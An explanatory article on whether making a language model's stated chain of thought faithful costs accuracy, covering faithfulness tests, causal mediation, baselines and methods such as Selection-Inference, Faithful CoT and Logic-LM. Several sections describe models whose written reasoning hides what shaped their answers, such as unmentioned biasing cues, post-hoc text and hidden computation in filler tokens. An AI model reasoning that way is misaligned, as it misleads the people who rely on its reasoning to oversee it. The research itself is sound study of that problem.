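# The accuracy cost of making a language model's stated reasoning faithful

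## What faithfulness and accuracy cost mean, and how each is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on all the text before it. Many models write out a series of steps before they answer a question, which researchers call a chain of thought, or stated reasoning. Writing these steps usually raises accuracy on multi-step problems, but they often don't show how the model reached its answer, even though they read as if they do. Since 2022, researchers have built methods that make the answer depend more closely on the written steps, and some of these get fewer questions right than an ordinary chain of thought. It is hard to settle whether faithful reasoning has to reduce accuracy, partly because the gain in faithfulness and the loss in accuracy both depend on how researchers measure them.

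### Faithfulness, plausibility and reliance

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues imagine a model that answers yes to any question about prime numbers. If asked whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum, it may write that the primes are 2 and 3, that their product is 6 and their sum is 5, and that the answer is therefore yes. The arithmetic played no part in that answer, and the model would still answer yes if it were deleted. Neither scoring the answer for accuracy nor reading the reasoning carefully would reveal this, because the answer is correct and every line is true.

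*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how early the final answer could be predicted as two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, wrote out their reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly call for recall, a small classifier reading the model's internal activations could often predict the final answer near the start, earlier than a second language model that saw only the written text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two predictions stayed much closer together. So whether a model needs its written steps can depend on the question.

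Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They argue that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model's process would not need the explanation. An answer key cannot measure it either, because a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation. For example, if a model writes that 2 and 3 make 7 and gives a wrong answer for that reason, its explanation is still faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any readable explanation simplifies and someone can always find a case where it fails.

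Some definitions of faithfulness include correctness. Barez and colleagues require the steps to be sound as well as accurate reports. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, define faithfulness as how reliably a model uses its steps to reach a correct answer. These definitions make a trade-off harder to study, because a method that only raises accuracy can also appear to raise faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition avoids this problem by leaving correctness out, and the evidence supports treating faithfulness and correctness separately. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) sorts chains of thought into four groups (correct or wrong, faithful or unfaithful) and finds that higher accuracy does not necessarily go with more faithful reasoning. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure how much information each step takes from the steps before it and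 find only a weak or inconsistent link between unfaithfulness and correctness.

Most tests measure something narrower than faithfulness called reliance, which is how much the answer changes when someone removes or alters the stated reasoning. The idea is older than chain of thought. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations that pick out words in the input, is based on the intuition that a model should become less confident when those words are removed. Reasoning is post-hoc when the model writes it after its answer is fixed, so the reasoning has no effect on the answer.

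Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, call an association between answer and explanation necessary for faithfulness. Readers take a chain of thought to be the steps that led to the answer, but if the model gives the same answer without those steps, they did not lead to it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, note that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a model might do a sum internally, settle on an answer, and then write down the same sum. But nothing ensures that the written sum matches the internal one, and no test of whether the answer relies on the text could confirm that it does. Calling the association necessary is therefore slightly too strong logically, but treating it as necessary is a sound working rule.

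Stated reasoning can be unfaithful even when the answer relies on it, because it may leave out something that shaped the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a prompt about a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, which includes the false hint that the sides add up to 32. A model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The answer relies on that step, but a reader can't tell from the text where the number came from. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, call this "biased reasoning" and call post-hoc text "ignored reasoning". A method can fix one of these problems without fixing the other.

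### Four tests on one question

Lanham and colleagues illustrate their tests with a problem about a people called the Huhulians, 30% of whom own at least one television. Of those owners, 24% have at least four. The model must find what percentage of all Huhulians have at least four, and the options are 0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%. In four sentences, the model restates the 30%, restates the 24%, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and names the matching option.

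In **truncation**, also called early answering, the experimenter gives the model the question with none of its four sentences of reasoning, then with the first, then with the first two, and so on, and makes it answer immediately each time. If the model picks 7.2% with no sentences, the text was post-hoc on this question. If it picks 24% until the multiplication appears, its answer depended on the multiplication. Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought per question and plotted how often the early answer matched the full one. The score is the area above the curve, and a score of 0 would mean that the text never changed the answer. Scores varied widely with the task. In an invented example, the match rate is 40% with no sentences, 40% with one, 60% with two, and 100% with three and with four. The curve's average height is 67.5%, so the score is 0.325.

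The score measures what the model can do without its written reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the model uses that reasoning when it is available. A model that could do a sum unaided may still take the result from the text.

In the **corruption** test, a second language model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning so that it contains a mistake, and the original model continues from there. In the Huhulian example, the 24% becomes 20%. The model then computes 20% of 30%, gets 6%, finds no such option, and picks 4.67%. Its answer has changed, so it did not ignore the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues offer this as a case of the model choosing the nearest option, but 6% is nearer to 7.2%, the original answer. If the model had chosen the nearest option, its answer would not have changed, and the test would have counted the reasoning as ignored even though the model followed it. Multiple-choice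 questions can therefore hide a model's reliance on its reasoning. Weak mistakes can hide it too. The second model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to 20% of its attempts may have failed.

**Filler tokens.** The experimenter replaces the four sentences with rows of dots. Each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers, and the benefit of a chain of thought might come from that computation rather than from the content of the sentences. If dots alone raise accuracy, the model can do useful work that its text does not show. Lanham and colleagues saw no such rise in 2023, but that result no longer holds for all models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3 on problems such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% when dots or counting sequences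 stood between the question and the answer. The researchers could also recover intermediate values, such as the age itself, from the model's internal states at the filler positions. The 2023 result is therefore not enough to rule out hidden computation in a current model without a new test.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use filler for a different purpose, to test whether the model's answer relies on its stated reasoning. They replace all of the reasoning with a single set of three dots and check whether the answer changes, much like truncating the reasoning to nothing.

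A **biased prompt** test adds a misleading cue to the question and leaves the model's reasoning unedited. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, do this in two steps. With the Huhulian question, the first step is to ask it without a cue, get 7.2%, and ask again with a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 24%. If the model switches to 24%, another language model reads the new reasoning and judges whether it states that the professor's opinion influenced the answer, not just whether it mentions the opinion. Answers switch around 1% to 5% of the time because of randomness or small changes of wording, so Chua and Evans chose cues that change more answers, typically 10% to 30%.

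Radhakrishnan and colleagues measure how much accuracy changes when the prompt contains a bias, which is simpler and needs no judge. But this shows whether a model resists the bias, not whether it discloses the bias's influence. A model that follows the bias and says so loses as much accuracy as one that hides it.

The tests can also give conflicting results for the same chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that failed the biased-prompt test and replaced them with dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the answers relied on chains of thought that never mentioned the cue. They argue that such chains of thought may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short narrative can list every influence on a model's output.

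### Two routes from question to answer

A small causal graph makes these distinctions exact. In the graph, the question affects the answer both through the stated reasoning and directly, because the model can still see the question when it answers.

```
question ──→ stated reasoning ──→ answer
    │                               ↑
    └───────────────────────────────┘
```

Influence along the lower route is a shortcut: it does not pass through the stated reasoning. Paul and colleagues measure both routes by mixing questions with reasoning that belongs to other questions. Their original question, $X_0$, is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the reasoning $R_0$ explains that the two gods rule different things. The altered question, $X_1$, replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and its reasoning $R_1$ explains that both are gods of the sea. Write $Y_{00}$ for the answer to $X_0$ with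 $R_0$, $Y_{10}$ for the answer to $X_1$ with $R_0$, and $Y_{01}$ for the answer to $X_0$ with $R_1$. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{00} - Y_{10}], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{00} - Y_{01}].$$

The direct effect is how much the answer changes when the question changes and the reasoning stays fixed, and the indirect effect is how much it changes when the reasoning changes and the question stays fixed. In practice, both are differences in accuracy, scored against the answer to the original question. Suppose a model scores 90% with the original question and its own reasoning, 50% with the original question and the reasoning for an altered question, and 80% with the altered question and the original reasoning. The indirect effect is 40 points and the direct effect is 10, so the model's answers depend mostly on the reasoning.

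A direct effect above zero is not always a fault. When a model receives a question about Neptune and a paragraph about Vulcan, giving the paragraph less weight is reasonable.

A large indirect effect also doesn't prove that the text is a full account. Zaman and Srivastava add the professor's cue to the question and track the probability of the answer it points to. To measure the indirect effect, they attach the reasoning that the model wrote under the cue to the clean question. In the Huhulian case, that reasoning might misread the problem, assert that 24% of all Huhulians own four televisions, and never mention a professor. The text can still push the model towards 24% when the professor is gone from the prompt. In their main experiment, they found indirect effects for the professor's cue on all three tasks and all three small models. They rightly take this as evidence that the reasoning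 was not purely post-hoc. It also shows that a model can rely on reasoning that isn't faithful, because the text carried the influence of a cue it left out.

### Accuracy cost and the choice of baseline

Accuracy cost is the number of percentage points of task accuracy that a faithfulness method loses relative to a named baseline. The name matters, because a single result can count as a gain, a draw or a loss. Take an invented method that trains a model to depend on its stated reasoning and then scores 78%:

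| Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Method's accuracy | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, direct answer without reasoning | 70% | 78% | −8 points (a gain) |
| Same model, ordinary chain of thought | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| Same model, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 83% | 78% | 5 points |

All three comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things. Comparing the method with direct answers shows whether the reasoning improves accuracy at all. Comparing it with an ordinary chain of thought shows how much accuracy a user gives up by switching to the new method. The comparison with a fine-tuned baseline, a model given further training on examples of the task, matters whenever the method itself involves training. Training on worked solutions may improve a model whatever the objective, so only a baseline trained on the same solutions isolates the effect of training for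 faithfulness.

Researchers choose different baselines. Radhakrishnan and colleagues consider few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a handful of solved examples, the most relevant baseline for their methods because those methods also use solved examples. Their few-shot baseline answers without written reasoning, so a method can improve on it and still score lower than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, whose results they also report. Paul and colleagues train small models, so they compare them with small models fine-tuned on reasoning text that GPT-3 wrote.

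Small differences in accuracy may also be due to chance. Radhakrishnan and colleagues test 300 questions from each of four tasks. At an accuracy near 80%, a sample of 300 questions gives a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a gap of one or two points on a single task is weak evidence of a real difference. Over all 1,200 questions, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points.

### The Pareto frontier

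Each method can be plotted as a point, with accuracy on one axis and faithfulness on the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of methods for which no other method is better on both. Suppose method A scores 86% on accuracy and 0.3 on faithfulness, method B 82% and 0.7, and method C 80% and 0.5. B is better than C on both, so only A and B are on the frontier. Choosing between them means deciding whether a gain of 0.4 in faithfulness is worth losing four points of accuracy, which the frontier doesn't determine. A hospital checking a diagnosis and a student checking homework might reasonably decide differently.

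The faithfulness axis is weaker than the accuracy axis. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rescale truncation, corruption and biased-prompt results to run from 0 to 1, then average them with equal weight. Lanham and colleagues concede that nobody has independent knowledge of a model's real reasoning, and that without it there is no clear way to weigh one test against another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their proof covers explanations that score or select parts of the input, not chains of thought, but the disagreements that Zaman and Srivastava found suggest a similar problem, so a method could be on the frontier under one test but not under another.

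A frontier also covers only the methods that someone has tried, and a new method that is both more faithful and more accurate than the existing ones would shift it. A downward slope between two known methods therefore cannot by itself establish that increasing faithfulness must reduce accuracy.

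## 2022: Choosing facts and drawing inferences in separate model calls

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind tried to stop a language model from jumping straight from question to answer. They split the reasoning between separate model calls and hid the question from the calls that drew conclusions. They reported higher accuracy than with an ordinary chain of thought, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline, and a later test with a much larger model showed a loss of accuracy.

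### Selection-Inference on a two-step puzzle

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, divide each step of reasoning into two calls. The method starts with a question $q$ and a context $C_0$, which is a list of facts and rules. A selection call reads both and picks a few statements, $s_t$. An inference call reads only those statements and writes one new statement, $i_t$, which joins the context for the next step:

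$$s_t = \text{Select}(q, C_t), \qquad i_t = \text{Infer}(s_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t \cup \{i_t\}.$$

After a fixed number of steps, the last inference becomes the answer.

One of their puzzles is to decide whether the statement "the squirrel is kind" is true. The context has three rules and fifteen facts, most of them irrelevant. The two relevant rules are that if something chases the squirrel, the squirrel is big (rule A), and that if something is big, it is not kind (rule B).

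| Call | What it receives | What it cannot see | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection 1 | The question and all 18 statements | Nothing | Rule A; the cow chases the squirrel |
| Inference 1 | The two selected statements | The question and the other 16 statements | The squirrel is big |
| Selection 2 | The question, the 18 statements and the new one | Which statements produced the new one | Rule B; the squirrel is big |
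| Inference 2 | The two selected statements | The question and the other 17 statements | The squirrel is not kind |

The last inference contradicts the statement, so the answer is "false".

When Creswell and colleagues let the model write freely in the selection call, it often made up facts. They therefore had the model score every statement in the context by how likely it was to come next, and used the highest-scoring one. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model isn't restricted to statements from the context. In one puzzle, Julius is a frog, and the only other frog, Greg, is white. The model's chain of thought falsely stated that Brian is a frog, combined this with the true fact that Brian is green, and concluded that Julius is green.

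### Accuracy on ten logic tasks

Creswell and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), putting five worked examples in each prompt. They also compared it with a model 40 times larger. Five of the ten tasks came from bAbI, a set of short puzzles about where people and objects are or what animals are like. The other five came from ProofWriter, where the model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of rules and facts. ProofWriter questions differ in depth, the number of steps needed to answer them.

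| Method | Average, ten tasks | ProofWriter only |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, direct answer | 2.94% | 0.34% |
| 7B, chain of thought | 41.32% | 15.73% |
| 7B, Selection-Inference | 58.75% | 57.93% |
| 280B, direct answer | 31.19% | 31.58% |
| 280B, chain of thought | 44.03% | 21.12% |

In the abstract, Creswell and colleagues claim an improvement of more than 100% over the plain 7B model. On these figures the improvement is about twentyfold, but the baseline is very weak. Guessing at random among the possible answers would score well above 2.94%, so the plain model must usually have failed to write an answer in the expected form. When they had the plain model choose among listed options instead, it scored 57.31%, only 1.44 points below Selection-Inference. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2023) revise that figure to 59.21% in the conference version. This is higher than the 58.75% they report for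 Selection-Inference, yet they still describe the plain model as significantly worse.

The 17-point gain over chain of thought seems to come entirely from ProofWriter, where Selection-Inference answers "true" if one of its inferences matches the statement and "false" otherwise. About half the statements are false, so a system that never derived anything useful would score about 50%. Selection-Inference scored 57.93%, only about eight points better. Chain of thought evidently had no such default, since it scored far below 50% on true-or-false questions. Selection-Inference also ran for exactly as many steps as each problem needed, which a user would not normally know in advance.

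Selection-Inference may have been less accurate than chain of thought on bAbI. If all ten tasks count equally, the reported averages imply about 60% for Selection-Inference, seven points lower than the 67% for chain of thought. This is uncertain, because Creswell and colleagues also write that their method almost doubled chain of thought's performance, which doesn't fit those averages. Only Selection-Inference reached 100% on bAbI's deduction task. It was also significantly better than every other method on ProofWriter at depths 0 and 1, though its lead shrank as depth increased.

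The conference version adds a check of the reasoning, for which two authors read 50 problems from each bAbI task. They judged whether each inference followed from the selected facts and whether those facts were in the context, as they always are with Selection-Inference.

| bAbI task | Chain of thought: facts in context | Chain of thought: correct inference | Selection-Inference: correct inference |
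|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one supporting fact) | 82% | 52% | 96% |
| 2 (two supporting facts) | 68% | 16% | 24% |
| 3 (three supporting facts) | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 15 (deduction) | 62% | 68% | 100% |
| 16 (induction) | 42% | 52% | 58% |

The gains on tasks 1 and 15 are large. Each task had only 50 problems, so the gains on tasks 2 and 16 could be due to chance. Both methods almost always failed on task 3. Separating the calls helped most when the model had few facts to select.

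Training helped with selection. Creswell and colleagues fine-tuned one model to select facts and another to draw inferences from them, which raised ProofWriter accuracy from 57.93% to 78.95%. They compared this accuracy only with prompted baselines, not with other fine-tuned models.

### Adding a stopping rule and a search

Creswell and Shanahan (2022) make a better comparison in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, because their baselines are fine-tuned too. They call a trace (the full sequence of selections and inferences) connected if every selected statement comes from the context or from an earlier inference. A trace is valid if it is connected and every inference follows logically from the statements selected for it. They call a system faithful if its computation mirrors this definition of validity, so their definition of faithfulness includes correctness, unlike Jacovi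 and Goldberg's.

The selection model refers to statements only by number, as in "sent 4. We know that sent 2 and sent 1", and a program then replaces each number with the statement itself. This guarantees that traces are connected, but they can still be invalid because the inference model can draw a wrong conclusion.

A further model, the halter, decides when to stop. After each step, it reads the question and the latest inference and outputs whether it can answer the question. If it can, it reads the inference again with the answer options, but without the rest of the question, and picks the closest option. If the system reaches its step limit first, it answers "Unknown". For ProofWriter, a simpler halter reads the question and the inference together.

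The system can also search over traces. A value model, trained on correct and incorrect partial proofs, estimates whether the newest step is right. For example, if the system kept two traces and extended each in five ways, it would score the ten results and keep the best two.

Creswell and Shanahan tested this on ProofWriter and on EntailmentBankQA, a set of school science questions that come with relevant facts. Task 2 of EntailmentBankQA adds irrelevant facts. All the models had 7 billion parameters. One baseline wrote a proof and an answer in a single pass. Another, called "free proof" in the table below, wrote the whole proof with the question included in its input and then used the same halter.

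| Method | ProofWriter, all | ProofWriter, depth 5 | EntailmentBankQA, Task 1 | EntailmentBankQA, Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof and answer in one pass | 65.4% | 60.4% | 64.6% | 7.8% |
| Free proof + halter | 79.9% | 44.6% | 78.5% | 60.3% |
| Selection-Inference + halter | 78.3% | 38.4% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| Free proof + halter + search | 85.4% | 56.8% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Selection-Inference + halter + search | 88.1% | 63.4% | 83.2% | 72.9% |

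Creswell and Shanahan conclude that faithful reasoning need not hurt performance, and their full system does beat the single-pass baseline on every task. The free-proof baseline is the better control because it differs mainly in whether the model can see the question as it writes its inferences. Without search, hiding the question lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on ProofWriter and by 6.1 and 4.4 points on the two science tasks, Task 1 and Task 2. With search, Selection-Inference scored 2.7 points above the free-proof baseline on ProofWriter, about the same on Task 1, and 3.3 points below it on Task 2. Hiding the question therefore reduced accuracy slightly in some settings, and search recovered most of the loss.

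The loss of accuracy came with fewer invented facts in the proofs. On Task 2 with search, the free-proof model made up facts in 40% of problems and Selection-Inference in none. The "Unknown" option was also useful. When the system chose to answer, it was right almost always on ProofWriter, and 87.5% and 83.7% of the time on the science tasks.

### Is the trace causal?

Creswell and colleagues call their traces causal because the inference call has to use what the selection call gives it. This design does guarantee that the question has no direct effect on the inference, because if the question changes and the selection stays fixed, the inference call receives the same text. *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (2024) expressed the same structure as a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before it.

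But the selection call receives the question, and the guarantee doesn't cover how it chooses. A model could guess the answer first and then pick statements that lead to it. In one bAbI puzzle, Julius is a rhino, two other rhinos are white, and a third, Greg, is green. The system selected Greg and concluded that Julius is green. Creswell and colleagues present this as a strength, since a reader can see which fact produced the answer. But the trace doesn't show why the system chose Greg over the two white rhinos, and it would look the same if the system had guessed green first.

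The risk is greater on EntailmentBankQA, where the selection model reads the answer options as part of the question. A misleading cue, such as a professor's opinion, would also reach the selection model and could influence its choice of facts without appearing in the trace. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' terms, the structure addresses ignored reasoning but still allows biased reasoning.

How much this matters depends on the task. In a strictly deductive puzzle, a valid proof supports its conclusion even if the model guessed the conclusion first. In the rhino example, the facts support two different answers, so the result depends on which facts the model chooses.

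Neither paper includes the truncation or corruption tests that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. Creswell and Shanahan altered the context rather than the written reasoning. When they replaced the facts for a science question with facts from another question, Selection-Inference answered 9.4% correctly and the single-pass baseline answered 30.0% correctly. On ProofWriter, they kept the rules needed for each proof and removed the facts. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 29.5% for Selection-Inference but only from 65.4% to 61.2% for the baseline, so the baseline had hardly been using the facts.

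These results are good evidence that Selection-Inference relies on the supplied facts, but they don't show that it relies on the written steps, because steps chosen to fit a guessed answer could give the same results. Creswell and Shanahan left the free-proof model out of this test, so the one baseline that sometimes beat their own model has an accuracy score but no reliance score. The papers therefore don't measure a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. The first such measurement came in 2023, with factored decomposition.

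In the ProofWriter test without the facts, Selection-Inference answered "Unknown" to 69.7% of questions and was right on 29.5% of all questions. If both figures cover the same questions, it was right on nearly all of the 30.3% it did answer, although it lacked the facts for a valid proof. A likely explanation is that the inference model sometimes states a rule's conclusion without checking its conditions. In one trace from the first paper, the selected rule was that if Erin is smart and rough, then Erin is white, and the selected facts were that Erin is green and rough. The model concluded that Erin is white, which a logic solver would not have done.

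### A test on a larger model, and the other costs

In *LAMBADA*, Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) independently tested Selection-Inference on PaLM 540B, a much larger model. Selection-Inference did worse than chain of thought on the deepest problems. Their own method, LAMBADA, beat chain of thought by 44% and Selection-Inference by 56% on a version of ProofWriter that includes unanswerable questions. On PrOntoQA, another set of logic puzzles, it beat them by 37% and 113%. These relative improvements imply that Selection-Inference's accuracy was about 8% below chain of thought's on ProofWriter and 36% below it on PrOntoQA.

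The main problem was again selection. Each inference makes the context longer, and Kazemi and colleagues found that later inferences were less likely to belong to the correct proof. The system also repeated inferences. In the ProofWriter problems they examined where it had missed an existing proof, its five inferences were all different only 29% of the time.

LAMBADA also uses separate model calls, but it works backward from the goal. To decide whether the squirrel is kind, it would look for a rule about being kind, find that the rule requires the squirrel to be big, and then look for a rule about being big. Since LAMBADA was more accurate than chain of thought, separate calls do not in themselves reduce accuracy. Selection-Inference's forward search better explains its losses here.

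Chain of thought also reached some correct answers without correct reasoning. Kazemi and colleagues checked 50 depth-5 ProofWriter problems that it had answered correctly and found a correct proof for only 28%. In the version of the dataset they checked, statements containing the word "not" were mostly false, so a model could often guess the answer from the wording. They argue that modular methods can't exploit such patterns. That is probably too strong for Selection-Inference, because its selection call reads the question. But a method that exploits these patterns less will lose some accuracy on a test where they help predict the answer.

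Separate calls also take more computation. The squirrel puzzle needs at least four calls where a chain of thought needs one, and a search multiplies the number. In the conference version, Creswell and colleagues argue that the total computation can match chain of thought's, because the two methods handle similar amounts of text and a model can score many statements in parallel. Kazemi and colleagues found that Selection-Inference made 3.8 times as many calls as LAMBADA at depth 1 and 11.8 times as many at depth 5. LAMBADA itself makes many more calls than chain of thought.

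Both DeepMind papers also assume that the context contains every fact the answer needs. Logic puzzles are designed this way, but most questions people ask don't come with all the necessary facts, and Creswell and Shanahan leave finding them to future work.

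## 2023: Letting a program or logic solver produce the answer

Selection-Inference hid the question from the model while it drew each conclusion, but the model could still draw the wrong one. In 2023, two research groups built systems in which a language model only translates the question into code or logical formulas, and a conventional computer program works out the answer. Both groups reported higher accuracy than an ordinary chain of thought on most of their benchmarks. Where their systems lost accuracy, the cause was usually a bad translation.

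### A word problem in two stages

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called Faithful CoT. A model writes a program with comments in plain English in the translation stage. A deterministic solver, which always gives the same output for the same input, then runs the program in the problem-solving stage.

One of their examples asks how many cars are in a car park if it starts with 3 and 2 more arrive. The model splits this into subquestions, notes which ones depend on others, quotes the supporting text, and answers each subquestion with a line of Python. The result looks roughly like this:

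```python
# 1. How many cars are there in the beginning?
#    (independent; support: "there are 3 cars")
cars_at_start = 3
# 2. How many cars arrive?
#    (independent; support: "2 more cars arrive")
cars_arriving = 2
# 3. How many cars are in the car park?
#    (depends on 1 and 2)
total_cars = cars_at_start + cars_arriving
```

A Python interpreter then runs the code and returns 5. Changing the 2 to a 4 would change the answer to 7, because the answer always depends on the code.

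The model uses other languages for other tasks. For a household robot, it writes a goal in PDDL, a language for planning problems, and a planner finds the actions that achieve it. For a story about a family, it writes that Vincent is Dorothy's son and Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter, and a small inference engine applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson. For general-knowledge questions, it writes Python or Datalog, a logic programming language.

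Lyu and colleagues tested the method with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. It beat chain of thought on nine of ten benchmarks. They give the gains as relative improvements, which their benchmark scores convert into points:

| Task type | Benchmarks | Chain of thought | Faithful CoT | Relative gain | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | 5 | 71.8% | 76.4% | 6.3% | 4.5 |
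| Planning | 1 | 86.4% | 89.3% | 3.4% | 2.9 |
| Multi-hop questions | 3 | 77.0% | 81.2% | 5.5% | 4.2 |
| Relational inference | 1 | 48.5% | 58.9% | 21.4% | 10.4 |

The gains are calculated from unrounded averages. The planning benchmark has only 103 questions, so its gain amounts to three more correct answers. The multi-hop average combines a large gain with a large loss. On questions about dates, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 81.6%, but a method that splits questions into simpler ones in plain English, without a solver, reached 76.6%.

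The loss was on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Faithful CoT scored 63.0%, which is 9.5 points below chain of thought and slightly below the 63.9% that Codex scored with no reasoning. When each method used a majority vote over 40 attempts, the gap with chain of thought grew to 14.6 points.

Lyu and colleagues examined the questions that chain of thought got right and their method got wrong. In 29% of these errors, the Datalog had faulty syntax, probably because Codex had seen little Datalog in training. Writing Datalog also seemed to make the English part worse: 17% of the errors involved irrelevant subquestions, 10% wrong facts, and 10% invalid reasoning from the facts. A solver also helps little with these questions, since the hard part is recalling when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, rather than comparing the two dates.

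The GPT-4 results overstate Faithful CoT's advantage over chain of thought. Faithful CoT averaged 91.6% on the five math benchmarks, compared with 77.1% for chain of thought. But the chain-of-thought average includes a score of 64.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems on which OpenAI had reported 92.0% for GPT-4. Faithful CoT scored 95.0% on GSM8K, which is 30 points above the chain-of-thought baseline but only three above OpenAI's figure.

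### Logic-LM: formulating, solving and repairing

*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to logic problems. In one example, Karen binge-watches any popular Netflix show, and she downloads a show if and only if she binge-watches it. "Black Mirror" is a Netflix show that she doesn't download, and the task is to determine whether it is popular.

In the formulation stage, the model writes each statement as a formula. The first rule becomes

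$$\forall x\,(\text{NetflixShow}(x) \land \text{Popular}(x) \rightarrow \text{BingeWatch}(\text{karen}, x)),$$

which means that for every $x$, if $x$ is a Netflix show and is popular, Karen binge-watches it. In the solving stage, a theorem prover works from the formulas. Karen doesn't download "Black Mirror", so she doesn't binge-watch it, so it isn't popular. In the interpretation stage, a simple rule or a language model converts the prover's output into one of the answer options, here "false". Logic-LM uses four different solvers, and the researchers chose one for each benchmark in advance.

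If the formulas don't run, the solver returns an error message. The model then receives its faulty formulas, the message, and examples of common mistakes and their corrections, and tries again. This continues until the formulas run or the model reaches a limit on attempts.

The table shows Pan and colleagues' results with GPT-4 before any repairs. When a translation didn't run, Logic-LM used a chain of thought instead.

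| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran | Accuracy when they ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (artificial deduction puzzles) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| FOLIO (logic problems written by experts) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

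The method's average gain over chain of thought is about five points with GPT-4 and nine with the older GPT-3.5. With GPT-4, it scored 15.6 points below chain of thought on PrOntoQA, although Pan and colleagues write that it outperforms chain of thought on every dataset. Every PrOntoQA translation ran, so the wrong answers must come mostly from grammatical formulas with the wrong meaning. GPT-4 made this kind of error on an ordering problem when it confused "below" with "above" and wrote that Dan ranks higher than Eve.

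Repair can't catch these mistakes, because they produce no error message. On FOLIO, repair raised the share of GPT-4's translations that ran without error from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy on those translations slipped from 80.4% to 79.9%. A wrong formula can still lead to the right option, so accuracy doesn't directly measure how many translations are correct.

The solver was most useful on long proofs. On ProofWriter, Logic-LM's lead over chain of thought grew from 7.1% on the shallowest problems to 39.4% on the deepest. Selection-Inference's lead, in contrast, had shrunk with depth. A longer proof makes more work for the solver but doesn't make the individual sentences harder to translate.

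### Planning, execution and failed translations

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, help explain why solvers work well on some tasks and badly on others. They collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that tested chain of thought against direct answering. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without it. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

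They then separated planning, which is writing the problem as a program or set of formulas, from execution, which is working out the result. The model wrote a plan and then either stated the answer immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or passed it to a solver. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub (deduction) | FOLIO |
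|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1% | 12.8% | 50.0% | 69.5% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2% | 15.8% | 53.5% | 72.9% |
| Plan, then step-by-step work | 94.7% | 49.7% | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 96.1% | 47.8% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| Plan, then solver | 94.4% | 68.0% | 91.7% | 70.0% |

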